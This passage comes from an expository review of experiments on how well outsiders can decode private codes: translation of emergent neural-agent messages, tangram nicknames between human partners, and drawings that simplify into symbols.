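| Chinese captions | – | 5.65 | – |
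| English captions by people | – | – | 0.29 |

The untrained agents give a baseline for messages that carry almost no information. The Chinese captions show how well the same software translates a human language. Its BLEU scores for all four kinds of agent code were at least as high as its score for Chinese.

Some translations are impressive. For a photograph captioned "Two men are playing a video game together", the software translated a message of one symbol followed by five copies of another into exactly those words. Other translations got details wrong. A man in a black shirt with a cell phone became a person in a blue shirt with a cell phone, and a table with a laptop and another monitor became a table with a laptop and a mouse. Levy and colleagues suggest that the software invents such details to fill out a caption of the usual length. They chose their examples from the 1,000 translations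 with the highest BLEU scores, so the examples show the method at its best.

### How much did the software decode?

The observer in this experiment knew a great deal in advance. The captions described the same collection of photographs the agents were talking about, so the software had an almost perfect guide to which subjects came up and how often. Goldwasser's group designed their theory for whales, for which no such guide exists. Before translating, Levy and colleagues also tried many settings for the agents' messages and kept those that gave the best results.

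The codes were also much smaller than they could have been. Six symbols from a set of 64 allow about 69 billion messages, but the agents' messages had an entropy of between 6.8 and 9.3 bits, the same as a code with about 110 to 620 equally common messages. (Levy and colleagues don't state the unit, but their figure of 14.3 for untrained agents would be too high to be possible in nats for a collection of this size.) At least 93 per cent of the messages in the test had already occurred in training. The software could therefore do well with something like a phrasebook of whole messages, and the agents could not have conveyed details such as the colour of every shirt.

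A low BLEU score is hard to interpret because captions share so much wording. "A man on a court with a tennis racket" shares "a man" and "with a" with thousands of captions for other photographs, and choosing the best of five references makes such matches more likely. The comparison with untrained agents doesn't show how much of the score came from these matches. A stock caption would surely have scored more than 0.07, so the software can't have been writing ordinary captions for the untrained agents' messages. None of the word sequences it produced for them occurred in the training captions, according to Levy and colleagues' measure of novelty. A better baseline would shuffle the fluent translations among the photographs. Levy and colleagues don't report such a test, so it is unclear how much of the 6 to 9 points depends on the content of the messages.

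The CLIP score is better evidence because it compares the translation with the photograph. Translations from the four games score 18 to 29 per cent of the way from the untrained agents to real captions. Some of that gain could still come from writing a sensible caption of any kind. The reported standard errors are about 0.02, and in three of the four games the advantage over the untrained agents is less than twice that.

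The messages certainly carried information about the photographs. In a separate test, Levy and colleagues used only photographs with a single labelled object and took the most common label for each message as its meaning. This predicted the labels with an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect, across 12 categories. In about two-thirds of the messages, one supercategory accounted for more than half of the photographs. But an observer needs the labels to find this out, so the test does not show that the software recovered the information.

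The Chinese comparison is less reassuring when judged by individual translations than by scores. One Chinese caption said that two zebras were strolling on the grassland, and the software translated it as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." A near symmetry produces this kind of mistake, because zebras and elephants appear in similar captions. The English is fluent and plausible, so a reader can't tell from it that the animals are wrong. The Chinese set was much smaller, at about 30,000 captions, which may be why it scored below the agents' codes.

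Codes from separate runs seemed to have little in common, even when the game was the same. Levy and colleagues compared how well the software translated messages about the same test photographs in different runs, and found almost no correlation between the scores. They conclude that each pair of agents had developed its own linguistic structure. This fits the relabelling argument, but it also raises a doubt about the translations. Some photographs are easier to caption than others, so software that decoded several codes well should tend to succeed on the same photographs each time. The near-absence of correlation could mean that the scores depended mostly on chance phrase matches.

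The comparison between games gives mixed support to the idea that richer codes are easier to translate. Levy and colleagues expected more complex games to produce more detailed messages and better translations. The supercategory game did produce the most varied messages, but their translations had the lowest BLEU score. Codes in which particular symbols stood for particular attributes also tended to score lower, although compositional structure should help an observer. Codes scored higher when whole messages corresponded closely to the concepts in the photographs. These patterns may not hold up, because there were only 12 codes and the scores were low. They also don't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because in their model a language is rich when its words have many links to one another, and a large variety of messages doesn't guarantee that.

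Translation from English into the agents' codes scored higher, with a BLEU of 39.3 for the category game and 14.6 for the supercategory game. Levy and colleagues see this as further evidence that simpler codes are easier to translate. But many category messages repeat one symbol several times, so the software could match much of such a message without capturing the caption's meaning.

For future work, they propose translating a message into English and back, then letting the receiver judge whether it still works. A consistently wrong dictionary could pass that test. It would be more informative to show the English and the ten photographs to a person who had never seen the code, and ask which photograph the English described. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and the agents' own receivers were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

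No one seems to have published a direct attempt to repeat or extend the result since. Unsupervised translation between human languages is still improving, but in small steps. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) trained several systems for the same pair of languages, each with the help of a different third language, and used their combined output to train each system further. Scores on chrF, a measure based on shared runs of characters, rose by an average of 1.7 points for translation from English and 0.67 for translation into English. Better software of this kind might reduce errors like the elephants, but it could not remove a true symmetry.

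### Earlier work that used the states

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) had an easier problem in *Translating Neuralese* because they knew the situations in which the agents sent their messages. They studied two reference games and a driving game in which two cars have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The agents sent lists of numbers, which the researchers called neuralese. The researchers also had transcripts of people playing the same games in English.

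Their idea was that two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker sees. For a message *z*, let β(*z*) be the probability of each possible state of the speaker, given the message and whatever the listener can see. The quality of *z′* as a translation of *z* is

*q*(*z*, *z′*) = the average of KL(β(*z*) ‖ β(*z′*)),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the average runs over the situations in which the messages would be used. The best translation is the one with the lowest *q*. If the sexton hangs two lanterns only when the troops go by sea, and an English lookout shouts "boats" only then, *q* is zero and the match is perfect.

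Andreas and colleagues proved that a good match of beliefs also limits how much reward the players lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and *q* is at most *D*, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2*D*) on average. If *q* is 0.02 nats, for example, the average loss is at most 0.2. In the experiments, their method did better than pairing messages that tend to occur in the same states, both at helping speakers of the two languages play together and at predicting what the speaker saw.

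The translation that gives a listener the most accurate belief may not be the one that leads to the right act. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, one language has a word for each of three shapes, while another has only words for "few" sides and "many" sides. The speaker sees a hexagon, and the listener has to pull one lever for large shapes or another for small ones. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but "few" makes this listener pull the correct lever. Andreas and colleagues chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents, not just cooperate with them. An observer who wanted only to predict or influence the receiver might choose the translation that leads to the right act.

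Andreas and colleagues say they had no parallel data, because nobody spoke both languages and an agent and a person might say different things in the same situation. Levy and colleagues nevertheless class the work as translation from parallel data, along with a 2022 study by Yao and colleagues that matched messages and captions for the same images. Levy's classification is more useful for a question about outside observers, because once the observer has a record of states for both languages, swapping "land" and "sea" changes the evidence. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) also starts from messages with known meanings, and looks for the parts of a message that go with each part of the meaning. On German and English text, its method matched "Commission" with "Kommission" and "like to" with "möchte".

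## Nicknames for abstract shapes

The neural networks in the photograph games had to build their codes out of meaningless symbols. Two English speakers can start with ordinary descriptions that any other English speaker can understand. But if they keep talking about the same unfamiliar objects, they soon replace the descriptions with their own nicknames. Psychologists have studied this process since the 1960s, and some have tested whether people who took no part in the conversation can tell what the nicknames mean.

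### From a description to a nickname

The usual task is a reference game, in which a director describes an object and a matcher picks it out of a set. The objects are often tangrams, figures made from flat geometric pieces. A tangram may look a little like a dancer or a rabbit, but it has no standard name. The same figures come up in every round.

Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer ran an early version in 1964. Atkinson, Mills and Smith (2019), in *Social Group Effects on the Emergence of Communicative Conventions and Language Complexity*, quote what one pair called the same image as the game went on:

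1. "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand"
2. "inverted martini glass"
3. "martini glass"
4. "martini"

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) explains such sequences as joint work. The speaker offers a noun phrase, and if the listener is unsure, the two repair it, add to it or replace it until both accept the result. They also try to keep their combined effort low, so they prefer a simple phrase that the listener can accept by letting the conversation move on. Once both have accepted "the martini glass", they no longer need to mention the wire stand.

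On this account, descriptions shorten because partners show that they have understood, and repetition alone is not enough. Michel Hupet and Yves Chantraine tested this in 1992 by asking people to describe the same tangrams repeatedly for someone who would receive the descriptions later. Without a partner to respond, the descriptions did not get shorter.

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, collected a much larger set of games. They analysed 83 pairs who typed to each other in a chat box and played six rounds with twelve tangrams, each of which was the target once per round. After every choice, the director saw which tangram the matcher had picked, and the matcher saw the right one. Directors used fewer and fewer words, but they cut less from a description if the matcher had got that tangram wrong in the previous round.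 The share of matchers who sent at least one message also fell, from 75 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the last.

### The words a newcomer would need

Descriptions in these games drift mostly by losing words that a newcomer would need. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" becomes "choir singer". A newcomer who reads the long version can look for raised arms even if the figure doesn't remind him of a choir, but with the short version he has to see the resemblance himself.

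Between the first round and the last, directors cut 94 per cent of pronouns and 93 per cent of determiners such as "the", but only 59 per cent of nouns. They also tended to keep words that they had used for only one tangram at the start. A word chosen from the most distinctive ones in a first description had a 24 to 31 per cent chance of still being in use in the last round, compared with about 3 to 7 per cent for a word chosen from the whole description. This helps an outsider, because a distinctive word like "rabbit" may pick out one figure, while "diamond" could apply to several.

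However, 43 per cent of the words in the final round had not been in the first description. Some were closely related to earlier words, such as "leg" in place of "foot". Others appeared in later rounds, such as "portrait", which one pair began to use in the third. One nickname was "Frank", and a newcomer would have to guess that it was short for "Frankenstein".

Literal language also becomes less common. When Atkinson and colleagues had pairs describe tangrams, the average description contained 0.83 geometric terms, such as "triangle" or "square", on first use and 0.26 by the fourth. In a 1989 experiment by Susan Fussell and Krauss, people describing a figure for somebody else tended to be literal ("a rectangle with a series of curves attached to it by diagonal lines"), while for their own use they might just write "spider". Strangers found the descriptions meant for others easier to match,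 which suggests that the loss of literal terms probably makes descriptions harder for outsiders.

### Why an outsider might be lost

Different pairs choose different names. For one tangram, Hawkins and colleagues found that several pairs settled on "ghost", several on "angel" and several on "flying", while many others used names of their own. The researchers compared the descriptions using vectors based on the meanings of their words. Each pair's descriptions became more alike from one round to the next, while descriptions by different pairs became less alike. The players seem to have had several workable conventions to choose from, as the sexton and Revere did.

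Speakers also act as though newcomers won't understand. In experiments by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) and others since, directors who had agreed on short names with one partner went back to longer descriptions with a new one.

The most direct evidence that outsiders have trouble decoding these conventions comes from overhearers. In a 1989 study by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, a director told a matcher how to arrange twelve tangrams in order, and the pair repeated the task with the same figures. Overhearers listened and tried to arrange the figures too, but could not speak to the players. They were less accurate than the matchers, although they heard the same words. Overhearers who listened from the beginning did better than those who started in the third round.

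The overhearers' main handicap was having no say in the conversation. A director stops explaining when the matcher is satisfied, and an overhearer who is still puzzled cannot ask for more. The pair may also settle on a name that he would never have accepted. Overhearers who started late also missed some useful words that the pair had already dropped.

Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues point out in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025) that outsiders in this and similar studies still did far better than chance. Someone ordering twelve figures at random would place one correctly on average.

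### Strangers reading the transcripts

Boyce and colleagues measured how much strangers can understand, using transcripts from an existing collection of six-round games with the same twelve tangrams. They recruited naive matchers online, people who had not played the game. Each matcher read everything the players had typed about one target in one round, including any questions from the original matchers, and tried to pick the intended figure from the twelve images. The matchers then learned whether they were right and earned five cents for a correct choice.

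These observers therefore knew English, saw all the candidate images and received feedback. An observer who sees only the messages has much less information, and might think that players who wrote "ghost" were talking about ghosts.

The original games differed in group size and in what Boyce and colleagues call the thickness of the communication channel. In thick games, matchers could type messages, the same person was the describer throughout, and matchers got feedback on everyone's choices. In thin games, matchers could send only four emoji, the describer changed during the game, and feedback was limited. Medium games allowed typing but otherwise resembled thin ones.

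| | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Channel in the original games | medium | thick or thin |
| Players in the original games | 2 or 6 | 2 or 6 |
| Naive matchers | 60 | 60 |
| Transcripts | 774 from 40 games | 2,392 from 163 games |
| Odds of a right answer, last round relative to first (95% interval) | 0.77 (0.53 to 1.10) | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.85) |

In Experiment 2a, the naive matchers were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing. They would have got the same score by recognising 59 per cent of the descriptions and guessing the rest.

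The last row of the table shows the effect of drift. A ratio below 1 means that last-round descriptions were harder than first-round ones. For a typical matcher and image, the ratio in Experiment 2a corresponds to a fall from about 66 per cent correct to 60, but the interval runs from 51 to 68 per cent, so there may have been no fall at all. In Experiment 2b, accuracy fell from about 64 per cent to 54, with an interval from 46 to 61. (These conversions assume that the models use two-player games as their starting point, with the thick channel in Experiment 2b, which fits how Boyce and colleagues describe the other effects.)

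Drift did less harm in six-player games and in games with a thin channel. In Experiment 2a, group size had no clear effect overall, but the change between rounds depended on it. Early descriptions were easier in two-player games, while late ones were slightly easier in six-player games. The ratio for six players was 1.49 times the ratio for two (interval 1.06 to 2.10). In Experiment 2b, the ratio for thin games was 1.55 times the ratio for thick ones (1.02 to 2.33), which implies almost no change between rounds in thin games.

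Boyce and colleagues had expected small groups with thick channels to produce the names that outsiders would find hardest to understand, because those groups' descriptions diverged fastest from those of other groups. The results lean that way, but both intervals come close to 1, the value for no difference.

### What makes a description hard

The image affected accuracy more than the round did. In Experiment 2a, the odds of a right answer were about 2.7 times as high for a tangram one standard deviation easier than average. Descriptions that had confused the original matchers also tended to confuse strangers, so some of the errors came from poor descriptions rather than private conventions.

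The length of a description made little difference. Experiment 2a showed no clear benefit from longer ones, and in Experiment 2b a description had to be nearly three times as long to raise the odds by 10 per cent. Which words the players drop seems to matter more than how many. A long description can also be uninformative. Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Two's company but six is a crowd*, describe a group of four who went through the geometry of one tangram in every round, including its diamond-shaped head, although nearly all the figures have one.

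Strangers had more trouble understanding unusual descriptions. Boyce and colleagues measured how similar each description was, on average, to others from the same kind of game. Similarity strongly predicted whether strangers would understand a description, especially in the last round. If their estimates refer to a full unit on the similarity scale, a description that scored 0.1 higher had about 1.3 times the odds of a right answer in the first round and about 1.5 times in the last. They did not plan this analysis in advance, but the result makes sense, because a stranger is likely to think of the same name that many pairs would choose.

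Boyce and colleagues also tested CLIP as an observer. CLIP is the image-language model used to compare translations with photographs in Levy and colleagues' study. Given the describer's words and the twelve tangrams, it chose correctly 31 per cent of the time. Boyce and colleagues then trained a small network, using descriptions with known targets, to choose a tangram from CLIP's scores for the twelve tangrams. This raised accuracy to 55 per cent on descriptions held back from training.

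The 31 per cent is the better estimate of what an outsider of this kind can do, because the additional network had learned from the players' own descriptions paired with the correct answers. For the comparison with people, Boyce and colleagues used a version trained on the whole collection, including the descriptions in the test. Even so, it gave the correct image an average probability of only about 38 per cent. Its probabilities correlated only modestly (0.33) with how often people were right about the same descriptions.

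The model did slightly better on last-round descriptions, though the interval for the difference includes zero, so drift did not clearly hurt it. It also did better on shorter descriptions. Boyce and colleagues suggest that long descriptions are less like the captions CLIP learned from. Words that help a human newcomer may not help a different kind of observer much.

### Reading the history in order

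In these experiments, the naive matchers saw isolated descriptions from many games, while the original players had heard every nickname develop. For Experiment 3, Boyce and colleagues picked ten games in which the players were accurate, shortened their descriptions a lot and used unusual names. They recruited 196 people, each of whom read all 72 descriptions from one game, either in the original order or shuffled.

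Reading the descriptions in their original order multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.20 (1.63 to 3.00), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 69 per cent. An earlier study by Tara Murfitt and Jan McAllister also found that strangers did better with the original order than with the reverse. Taking part in the game had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by a further 4.35 (2.77 to 6.89), although the original players may simply have tried harder.

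People who read the descriptions in shuffled order found last-round nicknames no harder than first-round descriptions. This is surprising because the games were selected for strong nicknames, but shuffling did not remove the earlier descriptions. By the time these readers saw "choir singer", they might already have seen the version with the raised arms. They also learned as they went, with their odds of a right answer rising by about 2 per cent with each description, or roughly fourfold over the whole game.

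The experiment therefore measures how much the order of the history helps, and is weaker evidence of how well a stranger would do with the nicknames alone. Experiment 2 comes closer to testing that, but its games were not chosen for unusual names. A reader who saw only the last round of the ten selected games might do considerably worse than 62 per cent.

### Do larger groups choose clearer names?

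Some linguists think that small, close-knit communities can use opaque expressions because their members know so much about one another, whereas people who often talk to strangers have to be clearer. Similarly, in earlier experiments with drawings, outsiders found signs from larger groups easier to interpret than signs from pairs.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for the same effect in words. Ten pairs and ten groups of three described tangrams over at least six rounds. In another ten groups of three, each member also had a different set of decoy tangrams on the screen, so the players shared less context. The researchers then asked 345 people online to match the fourth description of each tangram to one of 24 images.

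| Who produced the descriptions | Strangers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 48% |
| Groups of three, same decoys | 54% |
| Groups of three, different decoys | 49% |
| Blind guessing | 4% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of group. Overall it was 51 per cent, which is lower than in Boyce and colleagues' study, but the raters here had twice as many images to choose from. Accuracy ranged from 15 per cent for the hardest tangram to 82 per cent for the easiest. For some descriptions, no rater chose the right image.

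Groups of three used longer descriptions and more geometric terms at the start, but both differences had disappeared by the fourth use. The raters saw only these late descriptions, so the experiment cannot show how much less transparent the descriptions had become by then.

Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have been too small to find an effect, and that adding one person to a pair is a minor change. Boyce and colleagues ran a stronger test by comparing groups of two and six players. Their Experiment 2a gave some support to the idea that larger groups' descriptions stay clearer, but Experiment 2b showed no substantial effect of group size.

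Larger groups might choose names that outsiders understand more easily, because each speaker has to satisfy several listeners with different ideas about what a figure looks like. In the 2022 study by Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues, each additional player added about 1.7 words to the average description, and larger groups took longer to settle on their final names. The evidence so far suggests that the advantage for outsiders is small compared with the differences between tangrams.

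### Names for shapes the players never discussed

A nickname could work like a person's name and apply to only one shape, even if others look similar. If it works more like an ordinary noun, the players should extend it to similar shapes, and an observer who has learned it for one shape can make a good guess about others.

In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 pairs. Each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played a reference game with ten different tangrams, each resembling two of the original 20. Five of the ten came up as targets in every round and five only once. Finally, the partners described the original 20 again, this time for each other but without discussion.

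After the game, the partners' descriptions of these undiscussed tangrams were slightly more similar than before, by 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. The more a tangram looked like one from the game, the more its description resembled the name the partners had used for that one.

It is less certain that the nicknames caused the increase. The partners first described the shapes alone and later described them for each other, and this change could itself have made their descriptions more alike. The best check is whether the increase was larger for shapes that resembled a repeated target than for shapes that resembled a target seen only once. Ji and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 15.5 in favour of such a difference, but the 95 per cent interval for its size includes zero. One of the ten sets in each game also consisted of three identical tangrams, so some of the carry-over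 may just have been reuse of a name.

Ji and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to interpret the descriptions either, but their results suggest that a nickname keeps some connection to how a shape looks, which strangers rely on. They also found that players communicated more accurately and in fewer words about shapes that people tend to give similar names before any discussion. Differences in this initial agreement could explain much of the variation between images in the naive matchers' scores.

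### Worse than the players, better than chance

Much of the evidence that outsiders struggle to decode the nicknames compares them with players, who are nearly always right by the end of a game. The evidence that outsiders can decode the nicknames compares them with random guessing. An outsider who scores 62 per cent does much worse than the players but far better than chance, so Schober and Clark's results do not conflict with those of Boyce and colleagues.

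The other arguments for opacity are weaker than they look. Different pairs choose different names, and that kind of freedom defeated the spy in the lantern game. But "ghost" and "angel" can both describe the same tangram well. Although the names are arbitrary in Lewis's sense, a stranger can understand "ghost" without knowing why the pair preferred it to "angel", as long as one of the twelve figures looks more like a ghost than the rest.

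Speakers who lengthen their descriptions for a new partner show how much they expect the partner to understand, which may be less than the partner would understand. The longer descriptions are still sensible, because a few extra words can avoid several mistakes. If a newcomer had a 62 per cent chance of getting each nickname right, he would get about seven of the twelve tangrams right and five wrong, and his chance of getting all twelve right would be about 0.3 per cent.

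People can also find it hard to hide their meaning. In a 1987 experiment by Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer, pairs tried to hide which objects they were discussing from an overhearer, who could often identify them.

How much harm drift does is still debatable. Over six rounds, it lowered strangers' accuracy by perhaps six to ten percentage points in two-player games, and possibly not at all when the group was larger or the channel more limited. Friends or colleagues may use their nicknames for years, long after they have forgotten the original descriptions, and a game of less than an hour cannot show how opaque such nicknames become.

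The strangers' success depended on knowing English and seeing the pictures. An observer who knew no English and saw only one-word nicknames from the last round couldn't use frequency or sequence to match the words to the figures, because each tangram comes up once per round in a random order. There would be 12!, or 479,001,600, possible ways to match them.

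## Drawings that turn into symbols

A stranger has to know English to understand the nickname "ghost", but he could recognise a drawing of a ghost without sharing a language with the person who drew it. When pairs can communicate only by drawing, many outsiders can therefore understand their first messages. After a few rounds the drawings have far fewer lines, and some look as meaningless as the abstract symbols that Blume's players had to start with. Psychologists disagree about how much these later drawings still resemble what they stand for. If a mark resembles nothing, an outsider is in the same position as the spy below the belfry and can't tell what it means by looking at it.

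### From a theatre to a line and two circles

The drawing version of the reference game is a form of Pictionary. A director sketches an item from a list, and a matcher who has the same list tries to identify it. They may not speak or use letters or numbers. Simon Garrod, Nicolas Fay and others used a list of 16 items, many easy to confuse, such as "theatre", "drama" and "soap opera". Pairs played six games with the same items and swapped roles after each game.

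In *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*, Fay and Ellison (2013) give one pair's drawings of "theatre" as an example. In the first game, the drawing showed a stage with curtains, actors and an audience. By the sixth, it was a line and two circles. A stranger who saw only that last drawing would have little reason to choose "theatre" over "microwave", which was also on the list.

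Garrod, Fay and colleagues (2007), in *Foundations of representation*, found that repetition alone does not turn pictures into symbols. The change also requires feedback and interaction. Garrod's lecture slides, *Interaction and communication (5)*, list four levels of interaction: drawing alone for an imaginary audience, drawing for a partner who gives feedback, taking turns to draw while apart, and taking turns to draw while together. People who drew alone made their pictures more complex with repetition. Similarly, people who described tangrams without a partner did not shorten their descriptions. Fay and colleagues (2018), in *How to Create Shared Symbols*, later found that copying each other's signs mainly helped players understand one another, while feedback mainly made the signs more efficient.

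To measure the change, the researchers used perimetric complexity, a formula from research on how people recognise letters:

complexity = perimeter² / ink area.

The perimeter includes both edges of every line, so a line of length *L* from a pen of width *w* has a perimeter of about 2*L*. Its ink area is *L* × *w*, which makes its complexity about 4*L*/*w*. The same holds for a whole drawing if *L* is the total length of its lines and few of them cross. With a pen five millimetres wide, two metres of line score about 1,600 and half a metre scores about 400. The formula therefore measures how much someone drew, not whether it looks like anything, and a page of scribble scores higher than a neat outline of a bone.

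*Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, an earlier conference report by most of the same team (Fay, Garrod and colleagues), tested how well outsiders could read the drawings. Sixteen people who had not played saw a mixture of early and late drawings from many games, in random order, and chose one of the 16 items for each drawing. Blind guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The players' accuracy rose from 81 per cent in the first game to 95 per cent in the fifth. Outsiders identified 70 per cent of the drawings from the first game and 68 per cent of the later ones.

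That small decline came from the condition in which partners had stood side by side at a whiteboard. Outsiders had more trouble with these partners' late drawings than with their early ones. When partners had instead worked on either side of a barrier and exchanged finished drawings, outsiders read the early and late ones equally well, although these drawings had also become simpler. A drawing can evidently lose many of its lines without becoming harder for a stranger to read. Even the decline for side-by-side partners was probably less than ten percentage points, since the other conditions hardly changed.

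### Newcomers who missed the first drawings

Players who have simplified a drawing together can remember what it used to look like. To test whether the simplified drawing works as a symbol for people without that memory, researchers can replace the players one at a time until nobody in the group has seen the original.

Caldwell and Smith (2012), in *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, ran a drawing game with 16 chains of ten students. Four played at a time, one drawing and three guessing. The drawer had to convey colours such as purple and grey with a black pen. Any guesser could stop the drawing and answer, and everyone saw the answer and learned whether it was right. After each round the drawer left, the guesser who had been there longest became the drawer, and a newcomer joined. By the seventh round, nobody in the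 group had seen the first three rounds.

In one chain, the first player conveyed "purple" by drawing Tinky Winky, a purple character from children's television with a distinctive shape above his head. The second player kept that shape. The third player's figure was recognisably a simpler version of the previous drawings, but it no longer looked specifically like Tinky Winky. The fourth, fifth and sixth players drew highly abstract forms. Caldwell and Smith suspect that these players were copying earlier drawings and may not have known that the figure had ever been Tinky Winky.

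Another chain began with a drawing of a particular sweet, the "Purple One" from Quality Street, along with its tin. By the third round only a generic sweet was left. An outsider has to work out both what a drawing shows and why that thing stands for the word. The later versions of Tinky Winky were unrecognisable, while the sweet could still be recognised but no longer had anything to connect it with purple.

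In the seventh round, the three guessers privately wrote down their answers for three drawings by the current drawer and six from another chain. Of the 16 guessers who had been in their group longest, 13 identified all three of their own group's drawings and the other three missed one each, so 94 per cent of their answers were correct. These 16 guessers did much worse with the other chain's drawings, and were not reliably better at those than the newcomers. The newcomers did about equally badly with both sets.

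Caldwell and Smith report that newcomers and people looking at another group's drawings were right about half the time. Blind guessing among the 11 colours would succeed 9 per cent of the time, or 17 per cent for someone who knew which six colours the test used. Their description of the signs as mutually incomprehensible between experienced members of different chains is therefore too strong.

Most of the loss in clarity to outsiders seems to have happened early. Outsiders found another chain's drawings from the third round no easier to interpret than those from the seventh, and the time taken for each drawing had also stopped falling reliably by then. Caldwell and Smith mention a later check in which new raters found first-round drawings easier to interpret than those from either later round.

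The experienced guessers learned their group's signs quickly. Before the test they had seen each colour drawn only twice, by two different people, and had learned the right answer each time. They had never drawn anything themselves, so an outsider who watched the same drawings and learned the answers could probably have done as well. As Garrod and colleagues put it in 2007, what matters to such a viewer is "resemblance between sign and sign, not between sign and object".

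Seeing earlier drawings is not enough to make people simplify them. In *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*, Garrod and colleagues (2010) passed finished drawings along chains of people who did not interact, and the drawings did not become systematically simpler. Caldwell and Smith's newcomers had also watched the group respond to the drawings, so they could see how simple a drawing could be and still be guessed.

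### Groups that have to deal with strangers

Fay and several colleagues had earlier compared pairs with communities of eight. In a community, each player completed six games with one partner before moving to the next, until everyone had played with everyone else. Players in the pairs also completed 42 games, all with the same partner. In one community, players first drew "museum" in several ways, including two people looking at an exhibit, a room with a painting on the wall, and a building with a bone beside it. By the time they reached their last partner, all but one were drawing a simplified bone.

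Fay and Ellison tested how easily newcomers could learn the signs, using drawings from 16 pairs and four communities. They analysed the answers of 78 people, who each saw a drawing for a second and a half and chose from 20 possible meanings. The viewers then learned the right answer, and the drawing came up again until they had identified it correctly three times in a row. The score was the number of attempts this took, so the lowest possible score was three.

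| Who made the drawings | Attempts to learn an early drawing | Attempts to learn a late drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 3.61 | 4.34 |
| Communities of eight | 3.50 | 3.88 |

The viewers' first guesses followed the same pattern. Late drawings were harder to identify than early ones, but late drawings from communities were easier than those from pairs. Late drawings from both were about equally complex, so extra detail does not explain the difference. Fay and Ellison suggest that a community starts with more versions of each sign, and that its members adopt the ones that are both simple and easy to recognise. For example, a bone is as simple to draw as a line and two circles, but it is easier to connect with a museum because it looks like something found in one.

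Communities differ from pairs in more than size, however. Their members repeatedly meet partners who have not seen their earlier games. Granito, Tehrani and colleagues (2019), in *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact*, tried to separate the two effects. They divided 54 students into six groups of nine, two for each of these conditions:

- In the isolated condition, the nine formed three teams of three and played only with their teammates.
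- In the contact condition, they formed the same kind of teams but alternated between playing at home and playing with members of the other teams.
- In the control condition, all nine formed a single group. One drew, one guessed and seven watched, and the roles changed so that everyone played equally often with everyone else.

Afterwards, each player drew all 12 of the group's words again as they would for their home group. Half the words were concrete, such as "trap", and half were abstract, such as "envy". Granito and colleagues then asked 180 strangers to match these drawings to the words, and ten others to judge whether each drawing contained anything recognisable.

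Strangers' estimated chance of identifying a drawing was 38 percentage points higher for the contact groups than for the isolated groups (89 per cent interval 27 to 47), and 42 points higher than for the control groups. Drawings from the contact groups were also about 35 points more likely to show something recognisable than drawings from either of the other two. The isolated and control groups barely differed, although the isolated groups had three members and the control groups had nine, so group size alone cannot explain why some drawings stay easier to read.

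Players in the contact groups began to develop shorthand with their teammates, but it failed when they first met another team, so they went back to recognisable pictures. At first they returned to the shorthand when they played with teammates again. After more meetings with other teams, they tended to use the recognisable version with everyone, probably because one sign is easier to remember than two.

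The large groups in the two studies were very different, which may be why the results seem to contradict the benefit Fay's team found in larger communities. In Granito and colleagues' control condition, seven people watched every exchange, so all nine shared the same history and nobody had to explain a sign to a stranger. In Fay's communities, people played in pairs and each new partner had a different history. That is closer to the contact condition and could explain why their signs stayed clearer. Nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.

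The evidence for contact is also less solid than the size of the effect suggests. Each condition had only two groups, so one group's unusually clear drawings could have made a large difference to the result. Granito and colleagues got almost the same answer when they reran their analysis allowing for differences between groups, but two groups per condition are too few to estimate reliably how much groups normally vary.

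Granito and colleagues speculate that contact may have influenced Aboriginal Australian art in a similar way. Groups in Arnhem Land had frequent contact with one another, and their art often showed recognisable animals and people. On the more isolated Western Plateau, artists mostly used geometric motifs such as concentric circles and wavy lines. Ethnographers had trouble interpreting these motifs, and many stayed obscure without a local person to explain them. Religion, politics and the wish to mark a group's identity also affect art, so the comparison cannot show that contact caused the difference.

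### Which parts of a chair survive

A black pen can't show the color purple, and envy has no shape, so a drawing of either has to rely on an association from the start. The players can easily lose track of that association. The director can draw a visible object directly, so Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023) used pictures of chairs that both players could see in *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*.

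In one experiment, 69 pairs recruited online played a drawing game. One partner saw four similar chairs and drew the marked one with a mouse. The other saw the same chairs, watched the drawing appear, and chose as soon as they felt sure. Each pair drew four chairs eight times each, and four others only at the beginning and end for comparison. On the repeated chairs, accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent, the average time fell from about 12 seconds to 7, and the drawings used fewer strokes. Accuracy rose about twice as much for the repeated chairs as for the others, so general practice explains only part of the improvement.

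Hawkins and colleagues tested what outsiders could understand by showing the finished drawings to 223 new viewers. For each drawing, viewers chose from the same four chairs and then learned the right answer. One group saw all of one pair's drawings in their original order. The other saw drawings from ten different pairs, each shown at the same point in the sequence as in its original game. Between the first round and the last, accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points for viewers who followed one pair and by 5.6 points for those who saw a mixture.

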